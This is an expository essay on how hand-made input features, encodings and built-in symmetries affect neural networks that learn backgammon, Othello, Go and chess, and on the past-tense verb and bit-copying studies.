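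Agreement with the expert was a poor guide to playing strength. The network without hidden units and the one without features agreed with Tesauro about equally often, but the first won 50 per cent of its games and the second 41 per cent. The test counts every disagreement equally, although a single blunder can lose a game. Even a later network with 48 hidden units blundered. It beat Tesauro 11 games to 9, but made potentially fatal mistakes in nine of the games and won five of those by luck. Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated its real chance of beating an expert at 35 to 40 per cent.

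Halving the training set made little difference, so more examples of the same sort would not have helped much. Examples aimed at a specific mistake did help. In certain late positions, the network wrongly rated making a point in its inner board above hitting a blot. Adding one position with a low score for the wrong move had no effect, because such moves had high scores in so many other examples. It took about 20 new positions of the same kind to teach the network to hit.

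Tesauro and Sejnowski drew the weights of a network with 651 inputs and no hidden units to see what it had learned. Making a point had a positive weight at most locations, and breaking one had a negative weight. The network had learned this separately for each location because its wiring did not link them. Among the features, the number of inner-board points and the total blot exposure seemed to matter most. They also tried connecting hidden units to only part of the board, but generally found no benefit. Local wiring may suit backgammon less well than images because a man can hit a blot many points away.

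### Comparing positions instead of scoring moves

The "two or more" fault arose because the network had to score a change from one position to another. Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* removed the need for those inputs by giving a new network two possible final positions and training it to pick the one the expert preferred.

One half of the network received position a and the other received position b. The halves had identical weights, except that their connections to the output had opposite signs. The output therefore depended on f(a) − f(b), where f is the score that either half gives a position. Swapping the positions reversed the answer, and the network couldn't rank a above b, b above c and c above a. Weight sharing guaranteed this consistency, so the network didn't have to learn it.

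Each position needed only 289 inputs, none of which represented making, breaking or stripping a point. Tesauro trained separate networks for five kinds of position and compared them with networks trained in the old way on the same data. In the largest and hardest group, agreement with the expert rose from 58 to 65 per cent, although the number of weights fell from about 8,000 to 300. The combined system won 64 per cent of its games against Gammontool, up from 59, and 42 per cent against Tesauro, up from an estimated 35. Adding hidden units did not help, and Tesauro could not explain why.

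This work led to Neurogammon, a program that learned from expert games and took both the raw board and hand-made features as input. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that the program won all five of its matches at the First Computer Olympiad in London in 1989, becoming the first learning program to win a tournament.

### TD-Gammon

Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, had no expert to learn from. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how it started from random weights and learned by temporal differences from games against itself. After each move, it changed its weights by

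Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where Yₜ is the network's estimate of the result at step t, α is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all steps k up to t. ∇Yₖ stands for how much the estimate at step k would change with each weight, which backpropagation can work out. If the estimate rises after a move, the rule raises the earlier estimates too. The number λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction weaker for older positions. With λ = 0.7, which Tesauro used, the correction to the estimate from three steps earlier has 0.7³ = 0.343 times the strength of the latest one. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

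In the first experiments the network received only the raw board. It had 198 inputs, four per player for each point and six more for men off the track and whose turn it was. This code has a useful abstraction built in, because it can show a blot and a made point on different inputs. A weighted sum can therefore count a blot against White and a made point in White's favour. A single input for the number of men, with weight w, would not allow this, because one man would add w to a unit's sum and two men would add 2w, which has the same sign.

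TD-Gammon learned such simple sums first. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit blots, avoid leaving blots of its own and make points. Tesauro notes that a weighted sum of the raw inputs can express these ideas, and that with the sum it had learned, TD-Gammon already played better than a typical human beginner. After tens of thousands of games, it began to take context into account. For example, the 7 point is useful early on for blocking and as a landing place, but it becomes a liability once a player's other men are home.

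The best raw-board network had 40 hidden units and played 200,000 training games, which took two weeks on a workstation. Tesauro also trained networks with the same 198 inputs on more than 15,000 positions labelled with an expert's preferred move. The results against Gammontool can be set beside the earlier ones:

| Network | Hand-made features? | Learned from | Won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
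| 1987, featureless | no | 3,202 positions with expert scores | 41% |
| 1987, best | yes | 3,202 positions with expert scores | 59% |
| Raw board, expert-trained | no | over 15,000 positions with expert choices | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | yes | expert games | 65% |
| Raw board, self-play | no | 200,000 games against itself | 66.2% |
| Self-play with Neurogammon's features | yes | games against itself | 71%, still rising |

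By Tesauro's estimate, human beginners win about 40 per cent of their games against Gammontool, decent intermediate players 60 and experts 75.

An expert-trained network without features later did as well as Tesauro and Sejnowski's best network with them, using more positions, a different input code and a target based on preferences. Their 1989 claim that a few features were necessary for even minimally competent play was therefore true only of their own data and training method. The 1987 gap reflects what features added to that one way of learning.

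The raw-board TD network, which learned by self-play, won 55 per cent of 10,000 games against the best network trained on expert choices, even though it matched the expert's moves less often. It also won half of another 10,000 games against Neurogammon.

### What the hidden units learned

Tesauro published the weights of two of the 40 hidden units. In one, the weights for Black's men were negative and became steadily more negative the further the men had to go, so the unit roughly measured Black's lead in the race. This is close to the pip count, one of the features that Tesauro and Sejnowski had supplied by hand.

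The other unit responded to signs that a Black attack would succeed. Its weights were positive for points Black held in its own inner board, White's blots, and White men that Black had hit. They were negative for points White held in Black's inner board. Tesauro and Sejnowski had also supplied counts of held points, but this unit combined them with other facts into something closer to a plan of attack.

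An expert made these interpretations by looking at the weights. Tesauro didn't report removing either unit to see which moves changed, and we can't infer from two units what the other 38 did. Still, the network clearly learned some features that a person would recognise.

### What more games replaced

Training on more games replaced the expert's opinions and sometimes corrected them. For about 30 years, nearly all experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by slotting, which means leaving a blot on their 5 point in the hope of making the point on the next turn. Tesauro and Sejnowski counted it as a success that their network had learned to slot. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost men more highly. When it played out both choices thousands of times, splitting did better, and top players switched. A network trained on the old expert games would have been unlikely to learn this.

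Hand-made features remained useful even with more training games. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) rates the raw-board network as a strong intermediate player and the latest version with features as a strong master. Against world-class opponents, version 1.0 lost a net 13 points in 51 games, and version 2.1 lost a net one point in 40 games, where a plain win is worth one point. The later versions had also trained for longer and looked two moves ahead, so features explain only part of that progress. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that TD-Gammon with shallow lookahead played better than the best humans.

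Other researchers found similar results. Boyan reproduced Tesauro's finding that a network could learn backgammon from the raw board, then built modular networks. Matthews (2006) trained networks on backgammon and three related games, and they played better when their input combined the raw board with derived features.

It is unclear whether features let a network reach a higher level of play or only reach the same level sooner. Tesauro couldn't tell whether the raw-board networks had stopped improving or were still improving very slowly, and none of them had more than 40 hidden units. A larger raw-board network trained on more games might have caught up. Settling the question would require training networks with and without the features, at several sizes, until neither kind improved.

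More games also failed to remove the effects of the input code. The raw-board network played the early, complicated stages well but did worse near the end, choosing the best move in only about 65 per cent of racing positions, fewer than networks that Tesauro had trained on races alone. One would expect the reverse from a program that learns from results, since late positions are closest to the result. Tesauro concluded that the inductive bias of the code and the wiring apparently mattered more than the distance to the final result.

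The learning rule mattered too. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair used almost the same raw code, with an extra input to show when the game had become a race. They replaced temporal-difference learning with simple hill-climbing, which makes small random changes to the weights and keeps those that help in play. They argued that backgammon and the self-play set-up explained TD-Gammon's success more than Tesauro's learning rule did. But their network did substantially worse than the 1992 TD networks against the same benchmark program. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro suggested that hill-climbing had failed to learn the parts of the game that a weighted sum can't express.

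Backgammon is also unusually well suited to learning by self-play. The dice lead the network into varied positions, and a small change to a position usually changes the chance of winning only a little. The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but it made similar errors on similar positions, so the errors largely cancelled when it compared moves. Tesauro, writing 22 years before AlphaZero learned chess and Go by self-play, expected both games to be harder. The value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it, so choosing moves by a weighted sum of the raw board might produce worse play than a beginner's and give learning a poor start.

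## Go, chess and Othello: taking the hand-made features away

Tesauro expected Go and chess to be harder than backgammon for a network that starts from the raw board, and for about twenty years results mostly bore this out. Utgoff's *Feature Construction for Game Playing* (2001) attributed the difficulty to gradient descent, which can settle on a hidden unit that detects something only slightly useful. Changing that unit would temporarily increase the network's errors, so training doesn't change it, and the designer has to keep reworking the inputs until the program learns well enough. By the end of 2017, however, DeepMind had programs that played both games at a superhuman level from little more than the positions of the pieces. DeepMind had removed the hand-made features but kept other abstractions in the network architecture, the training data and the search.

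### Symmetry in the wiring

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move has to trap a line of enemy discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, Leouski and Utgoff (1996) used temporal-difference learning to train three networks, each on about 15,000 games against itself. All three received the same 64 inputs, one per square, with +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. They tested the networks against Wystan, a program with hand-made features.

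| Wiring | Hidden units | Separate weights from the squares | Result against Wystan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 55 | 3,520 | lost over 60% |
| Symmetric | 96 | 120 | about even |
| Symmetric, with three game stages | 288 | 360 | won over 75% |

The symmetric network divided the board into eight triangles of ten squares each, with each square on a diagonal belonging to two triangles. It had twelve sets of eight hidden units. Each unit in a set took input from a different triangle, and all eight used the same ten weights. Rotating or reflecting the board only moves the triangles' contents around, so the network's score stays the same. This network played much better than the fully connected one, with about a thirtieth as many learned weights on the connections from the squares. The three-stage version combined separate networks for the opening, middle and end of the game. Its advantage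 over the plain symmetric network may not come only from the stages, because it also had three times as many weights.

The wiring also made some distinctions impossible, because the score depends on what the eight triangles contain but not on how they fit together. Reflecting one quarter of the board across its diagonal swaps the contents of its two triangles without changing the score, but it breaks lines of discs that crossed into the next quarter. This can matter a great deal, since players capture along lines. Leouski and Utgoff show two very different boards that get the same score.

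Go has more symmetry to use. Players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround the most territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. A pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, except near an edge.

In 1994 Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski used this fact in networks that scanned small feature detectors with shared weights across a nine-by-nine board. According to *Nici Schraudolph’s go networks*, a later review of their work, a fully connected network needed 659,000 training games before it could beat Wally, a weak program. A network with scanned detectors beat a low level of Many Faces of Go, a stronger program, after about 3,000 games. The tests used different opponents, and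 training against a skilled opponent was faster than self-play, so the wiring may not account for the whole difference. Some of the networks also had to treat rotated and reflected boards alike, which improved their play but seemed to slow their learning.

*Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks* (Blair, 2009) describes a network with shifts, rotations and reflections built in. It had only 714 separate weights, and after training on a nine-by-nine board it could play on a full-size one without any changes. Its inputs were still partly hand-made, because they sorted groups of stones into classes by their liberties. Counting the liberties gave poor results, so Blair weighted each liberty by the network's earlier estimate of whether it would last. Blair doesn't report a comparison with a network without built-in symmetry, so the benefit of the symmetry remains unknown.

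### From 48 planes to 17

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Its networks received the board as a stack of planes, each a 19-by-19 grid with one number per point. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), had far fewer:

| Information | Planes in AlphaGo | Planes in AlphaGo Zero |
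|---|---|---|
| Current stones | 3 | 2 |
| Earlier moves or positions | 8 | 14 |
| Liberties of each group | 8 | 0 |
| Liberties after a move | 8 | 0 |
| Enemy stones a move would capture | 8 | 0 |
| Own stones a move would put in danger | 8 | 0 |
| Whether a ladder works | 2 | 0 |
| Legal moves that don't fill the player's own eyes | 1 | 0 |
| Constants | 2 | 0 |
| Whose turn it is | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 17 |

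AlphaGo's policy network, which suggested moves, had 48 input planes. Its value network, which estimated who would win, had the same 48 plus one for whose turn it was. A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens capture, often across the whole board. An eye is an empty point inside a group of stones that helps keep the group alive.

AlphaGo Zero also did without human games. AlphaGo's policy network had started from 29.4 million positions played by strong amateurs, and its search had used quick simulated games guided by tens of thousands of local patterns. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned from games against itself. But its designers still built in a good deal:

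- The network was convolutional and received the board as a grid.
- The program knew the rules, including which moves were legal and how to score a finished game.
- A search ran 1,600 simulations before each move in the training games, and the network learned to predict the moves the search preferred.
- Training included rotated and reflected copies of each position, and the search showed the network each position in a random orientation.
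- The planes recorded "own" and "enemy" stones, so the network didn't need to learn the same thing separately for Black and White.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used one method for several games. It stopped using rotations and reflections of the board because they don't preserve the rules of chess, where pawns move in only one direction. Its input for chess was 119 planes, which contained little besides the rules and the record of the game. Each of the last eight positions took 14 planes, twelve for the kinds of piece and two for repetitions. The other seven planes gave the side to move, the move number, castling rights and the count towards a draw by the fifty-move rule. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew opposite lessons from AlphaZero.

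Without the deleted planes, a Go program still has to detect when a group is short of liberties, and the newer networks had more layers to do this. Each three-by-three convolution carries information one point further. AlphaGo's policy network began with a five-by-five convolution followed by eleven three-by-three ones, so information could travel 13 points, not enough to cross the board. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network had about 40 three-by-three layers. DeepMind also trained this kind of network on human games, using only the 17 planes, and it predicted 60.4 per cent of the human moves in a test set. AlphaGo's policy network, with 48 planes, predicted 55.4 per cent in its match version and 57.0 per cent in its best version. The deeper network therefore more than made up for the missing features, although the two designs also differed in other ways.

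According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), however, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, although they are among the first things a human player learns. Information about ladders was among the hand-made features in AlphaGo's input.

### What the Go features were worth

DeepMind tested AlphaGo's policy network with some of its planes removed. The win rates are against the full version, first with each network choosing moves by itself and then with both using AlphaGo's search:

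| Planes supplied | Human moves predicted | Wins, network alone | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: stones and a constant | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12: also how long ago each stone was played | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20: also liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48: all | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Most of the improvement in prediction came from the eight planes that show how recently each stone was played, presumably because people often reply near the last move. AlphaGo Zero kept this information as past positions. Adding liberties didn't improve prediction, but it raised the win rate of the network alone from 30 to 38 per cent. As with backgammon, agreement with human moves was a poor guide to how useful a feature was.

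Liberties did improve prediction in a smaller network. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) removed one technique at a time from a network with four convolutional layers. The full version predicted 36.8 per cent of moves. Removing liberties lowered accuracy to 35.7 per cent, and removing the constraint that filters respect reflections lowered it slightly further, to 35.0 per cent.

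DeepMind found that symmetric filters reduced performance in larger networks, because they kept the middle layers from detecting specific asymmetric patterns. For AlphaGo, it applied the symmetry outside the network instead. Averaging the network's outputs over all eight orientations of the board raised accuracy from 55.9 to 57.0 per cent in a network with 256 filters per layer. But each evaluation then took about eight times as long, and the win rate with search fell from 55 to 5 per cent. AlphaGo therefore evaluated each position in one randomly chosen orientation.

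AlphaGo Zero succeeded without hand-made features, but they could still help a program reach the same strength sooner. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, tested this with KataGo, a program that learned from random play, as AlphaGo Zero had. Nine of KataGo's 18 input planes showed liberties, ladders and territory that no attack could take. Wu removed those nine planes and a few smaller Go-specific aids for a training run of about two days.

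Wu measured the effect in Elo points, the usual scale of strength in chess and Go. A player who is D points stronger should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The full version of KataGo reached 1329 Elo and the one without Go features 1168. That gap of 161 points means the full version should win about 72 per cent of games between them. The reduced version needed 1.55 times as much training to reach its level.

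Changing the training targets had a similar effect. Like Schraudolph's networks, KataGo learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, an abstraction built into the targets rather than the inputs. Without the targets for ownership and final score, it reached 1139 Elo and needed 1.65 times as much training. According to Wu, losing a game doesn't by itself show which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas ownership targets assign the error to specific points.

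These runs were short, so they show that the features sped up learning, but not whether they raised the final level of play. KataGo with all its improvements surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after the equivalent of about 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with 74 years for ELF. Most of those improvements had nothing to do with input features.

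### Putting features back into chess

Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, went the other way and added features to an AlphaZero-style network. Their basic code had 39 planes. They added 15 and removed two, for a total of 52:

| Change | Planes |
|---|---|
| Added: all of one player's pieces together, for each player | 2 |
| Added: the colours of the squares | 1 |
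| Added: difference in material, by kind of piece | 5 |
| Added: own material, by kind of piece | 5 |
| Added: pieces giving check | 1 |
| Added: whether the players' only bishops are on opposite colours | 1 |
| Removed: playing White or Black | −1 |
| Removed: move number | −1 |

The new code made the program 97 Elo points stronger, give or take 30, equivalent to scoring about 64 per cent against the old version. Its accuracy at predicting moves hardly changed (from 58.63 to 58.67 per cent), but it predicted the results of games better. A network could work out all the new features from the old planes, but Czech and colleagues argue that supplying them saves it from having to do so.

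Some of these features are trivial to compute. The plane that shows all of a player's pieces is just the sum of six others, so the first layer could produce the same effect by weighting those six equally. Yet the researchers found that the two planes of this kind influenced the network's evaluation more than any other new plane. An input can make a function easier for gradient descent to find without adding any information, as when Ahmad and Tesauro changed "off" from 0 to −1. Providing the material count saves the network more computation, since a convolution covers only a small patch and several layers are needed to add up a whole board.

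The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new planes from that of the two deletions. Czech and colleagues removed the player's colour because White usually does slightly better, which can distort the evaluation of a position, so this deletion may also have helped. They trained on about a million games between strong human players, and the benefit might be smaller with the far larger amounts of data that self-play provides. Their often-quoted gain of 180 Elo also includes the effect of changing the outputs so that the network predicts wins, draws and losses separately, as well as the length of the game.

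### Telling a transformer where the squares are

Convolution suits chess less well than Go, because a bishop or rook can act from the other side of the board. The strongest chess networks have therefore moved to transformers, which treat the 64 squares as 64 separate items called tokens. In each layer, every square collects information from the others. How much square i takes from square j depends on

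eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers computed from what the network currently holds about the two squares, and bᵢⱼ depends on where the squares are. The weights that produce q and k are the same for every square. Without some code for position, the network would judge a chess position only by which pieces were on the board and ignore where they stood.

Researchers have tried several position codes. An absolute code adds a learned label to each square before the comparison. A relative code learns one value of b for each displacement, such as two up and one across, and uses it everywhere on the board. A pairwise code learns separate numbers for every pair of squares. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, compared these three, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested a fourth, in which the network computes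 b from the whole board, so that the geometry can change during a game:

| Position code | Moves predicted, 2024 | Moves predicted, 2026 | Elo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 57.4% | 56.6% | 0 |
| Relative | 58.2% | 57.5% | 40 |
| Pairwise | 59.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Computed from the board | not tested | 58.5% | 83 |

The Elo figures have a margin of error of 18 points. In 2024, doubling the size of the network would have raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, less than the gain from switching from the absolute to the pairwise code. In 2026, a network with the board-dependent code matched one with the absolute code while using about a third fewer weights.

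The pairwise code does better than the relative code even though it builds in less about chess, dropping the assumption that a displacement means the same thing everywhere on the board. Neither code includes the moves of the pieces, but the design gave the network a convenient place to store relations between squares, and the network learned the moves in training. Monroe and Chalmers found that most of the attention heads in their largest model (the parts that compare squares) linked squares that were a particular piece's move apart.

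A poor position encoding can give a network the wrong geometry. Monroe and colleagues criticise an earlier chess transformer that numbered the squares in one long row and weakened attention between squares that were farther apart in that row. This numbering put two opposite corners of the board as far apart as possible, although a bishop can move between them in one turn.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They suggest that its exact input and position codes probably make little difference, since the network can learn how best to represent the information. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the position code as a 64-by-64 matrix of how pieces move between squares, so Leela did start with some built-in chess geometry.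 Leela also had a mechanism in every layer that adjusts attention to suit the board, much like the 2026 code. That may be why the code at the input mattered less.

The benefit also depends on the task. When Monroe and colleagues trained networks to predict the moves of human players, the relative code did no better than the absolute one (54.6 and 54.7 per cent), while the board-dependent code reached 55.4 per cent. Their full design made Leela 105 to 112 Elo points stronger than a convolutional network of about the same size did. The two networks differed in their whole architecture, so the position code accounts for only part of the gain. Leela won several tournaments with networks of this kind, against fields that included Stockfish, usually the strongest chess program.

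### A board learned from lists of moves

A designer can also leave the board itself out of the input. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves, with 60 symbols for the squares where a player can move. The network received neither the rules nor any information about which symbols stood for neighbouring squares. After it had trained on about 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal about once in 10,000 times.

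Li's team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Probes that could only take a weighted sum of this activity got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2 per cent wrong at the network's best layer. When the team altered the activity so that a disc changed colour according to the probe, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, which showed that it was using this internal board to choose moves.

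In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that the simple probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a weighted sum of the network's activations got more than 99 per cent of squares right. These labels suit the task because a legal move traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour those are, and the network applies the same weights at every turn. If it worked in terms of black and white, it would need two versions of each rule. The Othello network learned from move lists the same abstraction that AlphaGo Zero's designers had supplied by hand.

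Monroe and colleagues point to evidence that chess models trained on move lists use some of their capacity to rebuild the board at every move. An earlier model of that kind, with 355 million weights, predicted 55.7 per cent of human moves. Their smallest main model, which received the squares directly, predicted 55.4 per cent with 5 million weights, and one with 79 million predicted 57.1 per cent. The models also learned from different sets of games, so the input representation may not explain all of the difference.

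### Rings of stones

Superhuman Go programs have a weakness that average playing strength doesn't reveal. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main method is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo without computer help. The attack also works, though less often, against other programs trained in a similar way.

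One explanation is the network's architecture. A convolutional network has to work out the state of a long group by passing information from stone to stone. In a chain with two ends, the information stops at the ends, but in a ring it can return to where it started, and the network might count the same liberties twice. KataGo's hand-made features give only limited protection. A program counts the liberties for these inputs, so they are correct for rings too, but Wu's version had input planes only for groups with one, two or three liberties. These planes don't mark a large ring until it is down to three liberties.

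A second explanation is that rings are rare in self-play, so the network had few examples to learn from, much like a tic-tac-toe network that has never seen a piece on square 9. If so, training on more rings should help.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested both ideas. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training, which protected it against the original attack, but a newly trained attacker still won 91 per cent of games. Tseng's team then alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for several rounds. A new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the resulting version. The team also trained a Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network, and an attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games, again mainly with rings.

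The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the only cause, since attention can connect distant stones directly. The architecture could still be part of the cause, because a transformer also has a fixed number of layers in which to trace a group. Training on extra examples stopped particular versions of the attack, but the networks didn't learn a rule that covered all rings. A short conventional program can find every liberty of a group of any shape by marking each point it has visited. The networks seem to have learned a method that works on the shapes common in self-play but fails on unusual ones.

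### A concept planted in the first weights

A designer can also put a concept into a network's starting weights and then let training keep, change or discard it. A 2026 experiment did this with Domineering, a game in which one player places vertical dominoes on a grid, the other places horizontal ones, and the first player unable to move loses. On a 16-by-16 board divided into sixteen sectors, a small network learned to evaluate positions, choose moves, and predict how many more vertical than horizontal moves each sector allowed.

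The experimenter then copied the small network into the first three layers of a larger one. The new units in those layers started with output weights of zero, so at first they had no effect on what the copied part computed. The larger network trained only on the game, with no reward for keeping track of sectors. The experimenter compared it with a large network that had ordinary random weights and with one containing a small network that had never learned the sector task, training each kind three times.

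After training, a probe at the third layer explained about 33 per cent of the variation in sector counts in networks with the planted concept and about 28 per cent in networks with random starting weights. Networks that contained a small network trained without the sector task scored below the random ones, so the higher score came from the planted concept rather than from copying in a trained network.

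The trace was small, and the difference shrank as training went on. One curve fitted to the data levels off at a difference of slightly more than 4 percentage points, while another shows no sign of a lasting difference, so longer training might remove the difference entirely. The experimenter did not test whether the network used this information to choose moves. Both kinds of network with copied parts learned the game faster than the random ones, but they also had the benefit of the small network's earlier training.

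## Rules, digits and grids: tasks outside games

The best-known dispute about built-in input codes is over English verbs. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) trained a network to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. Their report became a chapter in the same 1986 book that describes the tic-tac-toe network. Children often say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again, and many researchers took the middle stage as evidence that the children had learned a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network without explicit rules could go through the same stages.

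### A code for the sounds of verbs

A word is a sequence of sounds, but a network's input units have no order. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore described each word by its triples, each made up of a sound and its two neighbours. With # for the edge of a word, "kill" becomes #ki, kil and il#, and "killed" becomes #ki, kil, ild and ld#. With 35 sounds there are more than 42,000 triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would take about two billion weights. So they described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether it is voiced (made with the vocal cords vibrating, like d but not t), and gave the network units for triples of features. One unit, for example, turns on when a vowel stands between two consonants that block airflow through the mouth, as in "kid". They kept 460 of the 1,210 possible units for the input, used a matching 460 for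 the output, and connected every input unit to every output unit, with no hidden units.

Rumelhart and McClelland also blurred the code. Whenever a word turned on a unit, the program turned on some other units that matched it on the middle sound and one of the neighbouring sounds. Training on one verb therefore also changed weights that similar verbs used. They wrote that they did this to make the network generalise faster.

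They explained the three stages with a smaller example. Each input pattern has three units on, one from units 1 to 3, one from units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One of the 18 patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays the same. The network first trained on the exception and one regular pattern, and got both nearly right. After ten passes through all 18 patterns, it applied the rule to the exception too. After 500 passes, it got nearly everything right. The middle stage came about because regular patterns suddenly outnumbered the exception 17 to one when the training set changed. The verb network had a similar schedule, with ten common verbs first and 410 more later.

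After about 200 passes, the verb network could produce the past tenses it had trained on, including irregular ones such as "went". It did less well on 72 regular verbs it had not seen. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, counted 20 serious failures, or 28 per cent. For six of these it produced no answer strong enough to count, and its other errors included "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children in one experiment gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that children improve as they grow up, and that adults do not make errors like "membled".

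### What the sound code supplied

Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, argued that such networks had rule-based representations built in. For example, as Pinker and Prince explain, Lachter and Bever showed that blurring partly restores the single sound as a unit, which the triples had broken up.

The features also encoded voicing, which helps determine the regular past-tense ending. The ending is t after most unvoiced sounds, as in "walked", and d after most voiced ones, as in "jogged". Verbs that end in t or d take an extra syllable, as in "melted". The network had input units for a voiced or unvoiced sound at the end of a word, so a weighted sum could come close to the right choice between t and d. It still had to learn which of the 460 inputs mattered, but it didn't have to discover voicing, as it would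 have if the 35 sounds had only been numbered.

Pinker and Prince agreed that blurring pushed the network in the right direction, but their main complaint was that the code was bad. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike and English has often swapped sounds in this way ("bird" was once "brid"). In the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but both words have the same set of triples, so the network cannot tell them apart. The code also makes reversing a word as easy to learn as copying it, though no known language forms words by reversing them. As in the scrambled-board argument, reversal only changes which output unit stands for which triple, and the network started with all its weights at zero, so nothing favoured one arrangement over another.

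The code therefore supplied distinctions that matter for the past tense but hid similarities that people hear easily. Later researchers changed it. *Implementations are not conceptualizations* (MacWhinney and Leinbach, 1991) revised the model to answer both critiques, and *Rules or Connections?* (Daugherty and Seidenberg, 1992) reported a network that produced regular and irregular forms and generalised well. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a recurrent network that read a verb one sound at a time, so it needed no triples, and it handled new regular verbs well. The following year, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks' answers for invented verbs varied with their random starting weights and matched people's answers less closely than Kirov and Cotterell's results had suggested.

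These results show that networks in general don't share the faults of the 1986 code, but they don't settle how people form past tenses. McClelland and Patterson describe the remaining disagreement in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. If people have a separate rule, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it to all kinds of verbs alike. If people have something like a network, children should acquire the ending gradually, and their use of it should depend on a verb's sound and meaning.

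### Copying the last bit

Gary Marcus, who had worked with Pinker, looked for a rule so simple that a failure to learn it would be hard to blame on the details of English. In 1998 Marcus trained networks to copy their input. Take numbers from 0 to 15, written as four binary digits, or bits, and train a network on the even ones only:

| Number | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0010 | 0010 |
| 6 | 0110 | 0110 |
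| 12 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 15 (test) | 1111 | ? |

People usually answer 1111. The network answers 1110, for reasons that are easy to follow if each input connects directly to each output:

1. Every even number ends in 0, so the last input is never on during training and, like the inputs for the always-empty square 9, keeps its random starting weights.
2. The target for the last output is always 0. Whenever that output is above zero, its error signal is negative, which lowers its bias and the weights from any inputs that are on.
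3. Suppose its bias has reached −5 and the weight from the last input is still 0.2. For 1111, its sum is at most −4.8, because the other three weights have also fallen below zero. Its activity is then less than 0.01, so the last bit comes out as 0.

The other three outputs have learned to copy, but this doesn't help the last output because each output has its own weights. Adding hidden units doesn't remove the problem, because the last output still has its own weights connecting it to them, and training has only ever pushed that output towards 0.

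Writing "off" as −1 changes the mistake without correcting it. The last input is now −1 on every training example, so its weight to the last output rises by as much as the bias falls. On an odd number the input is +1, so the two changes cancel and the sum is roughly what it was before training. The last output is then about midway between "on" and "off", instead of close to the wrong value.

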